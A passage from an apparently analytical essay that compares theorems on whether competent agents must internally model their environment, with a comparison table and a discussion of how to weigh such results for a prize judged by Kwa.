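| Toy coherence theorem | Behaviour | No | No | No | Values that an observer constructs |
| Good Regulator | Behaviour | No | No | No | No |
| Gooder Regulator | Content of an assumed memory | No | Yes | No | No |
| Richens and Everitt | Behaviour | No | Partly: the policy observes some variables | Yes | No |
| Richens and colleagues | Behaviour | No | No | Yes, for every goal | No |
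| Cifuentes | Behaviour | No | Yes, but the goals name the hidden states | Yes, with a shortfall below ½ | No |
| Harwood and colleagues | Behaviour | No | No | No | No |
| Nayebi, memory theorem | Distinctions that any memory must keep | No | Yes | Yes, on average | No |
| Cross | Loops in the state diagram | Yes | Not the subject: the input includes the starting state and goal | Yes | No |

Only Cross's theorem both excludes lookup tables and reaches a conclusion about the machine itself. On the strict position, it is the only result in the table with a good case for a share of Kwa's money, but the share would be small because two states on loops are very little structure. A judge who takes the graded position would probably pay more for the 2025 recovery theorem, which yields a complete transition model and also shows that competence at one-step goals is not enough. On either position,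 no theorem in the table shows that good performance requires a planner or a stored goal.

Counting favourable answers is a poor way to score a result, because some are much easier to obtain than others. For example, Cifuentes could easily cover hidden state because the goals have no deadline. The first two questions deserve the most weight because they determine whether a result is about structure at all, while the others concern how widely it applies.

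How closely the test tasks resemble the conclusion also matters. Harwood and colleagues find the goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural, and note that success at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The theorem isn't trivial, because its proof must still cover policies that often choose the worse bet, but tasks designed to reveal a quantity are likely to reveal it. Conversely, Nayebi points out that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. A result is therefore more impressive if its tasks are ones that people would want a system to do anyway, such as reaching a place before a deadline, and if recovering the model from them takes a nontrivial proof.
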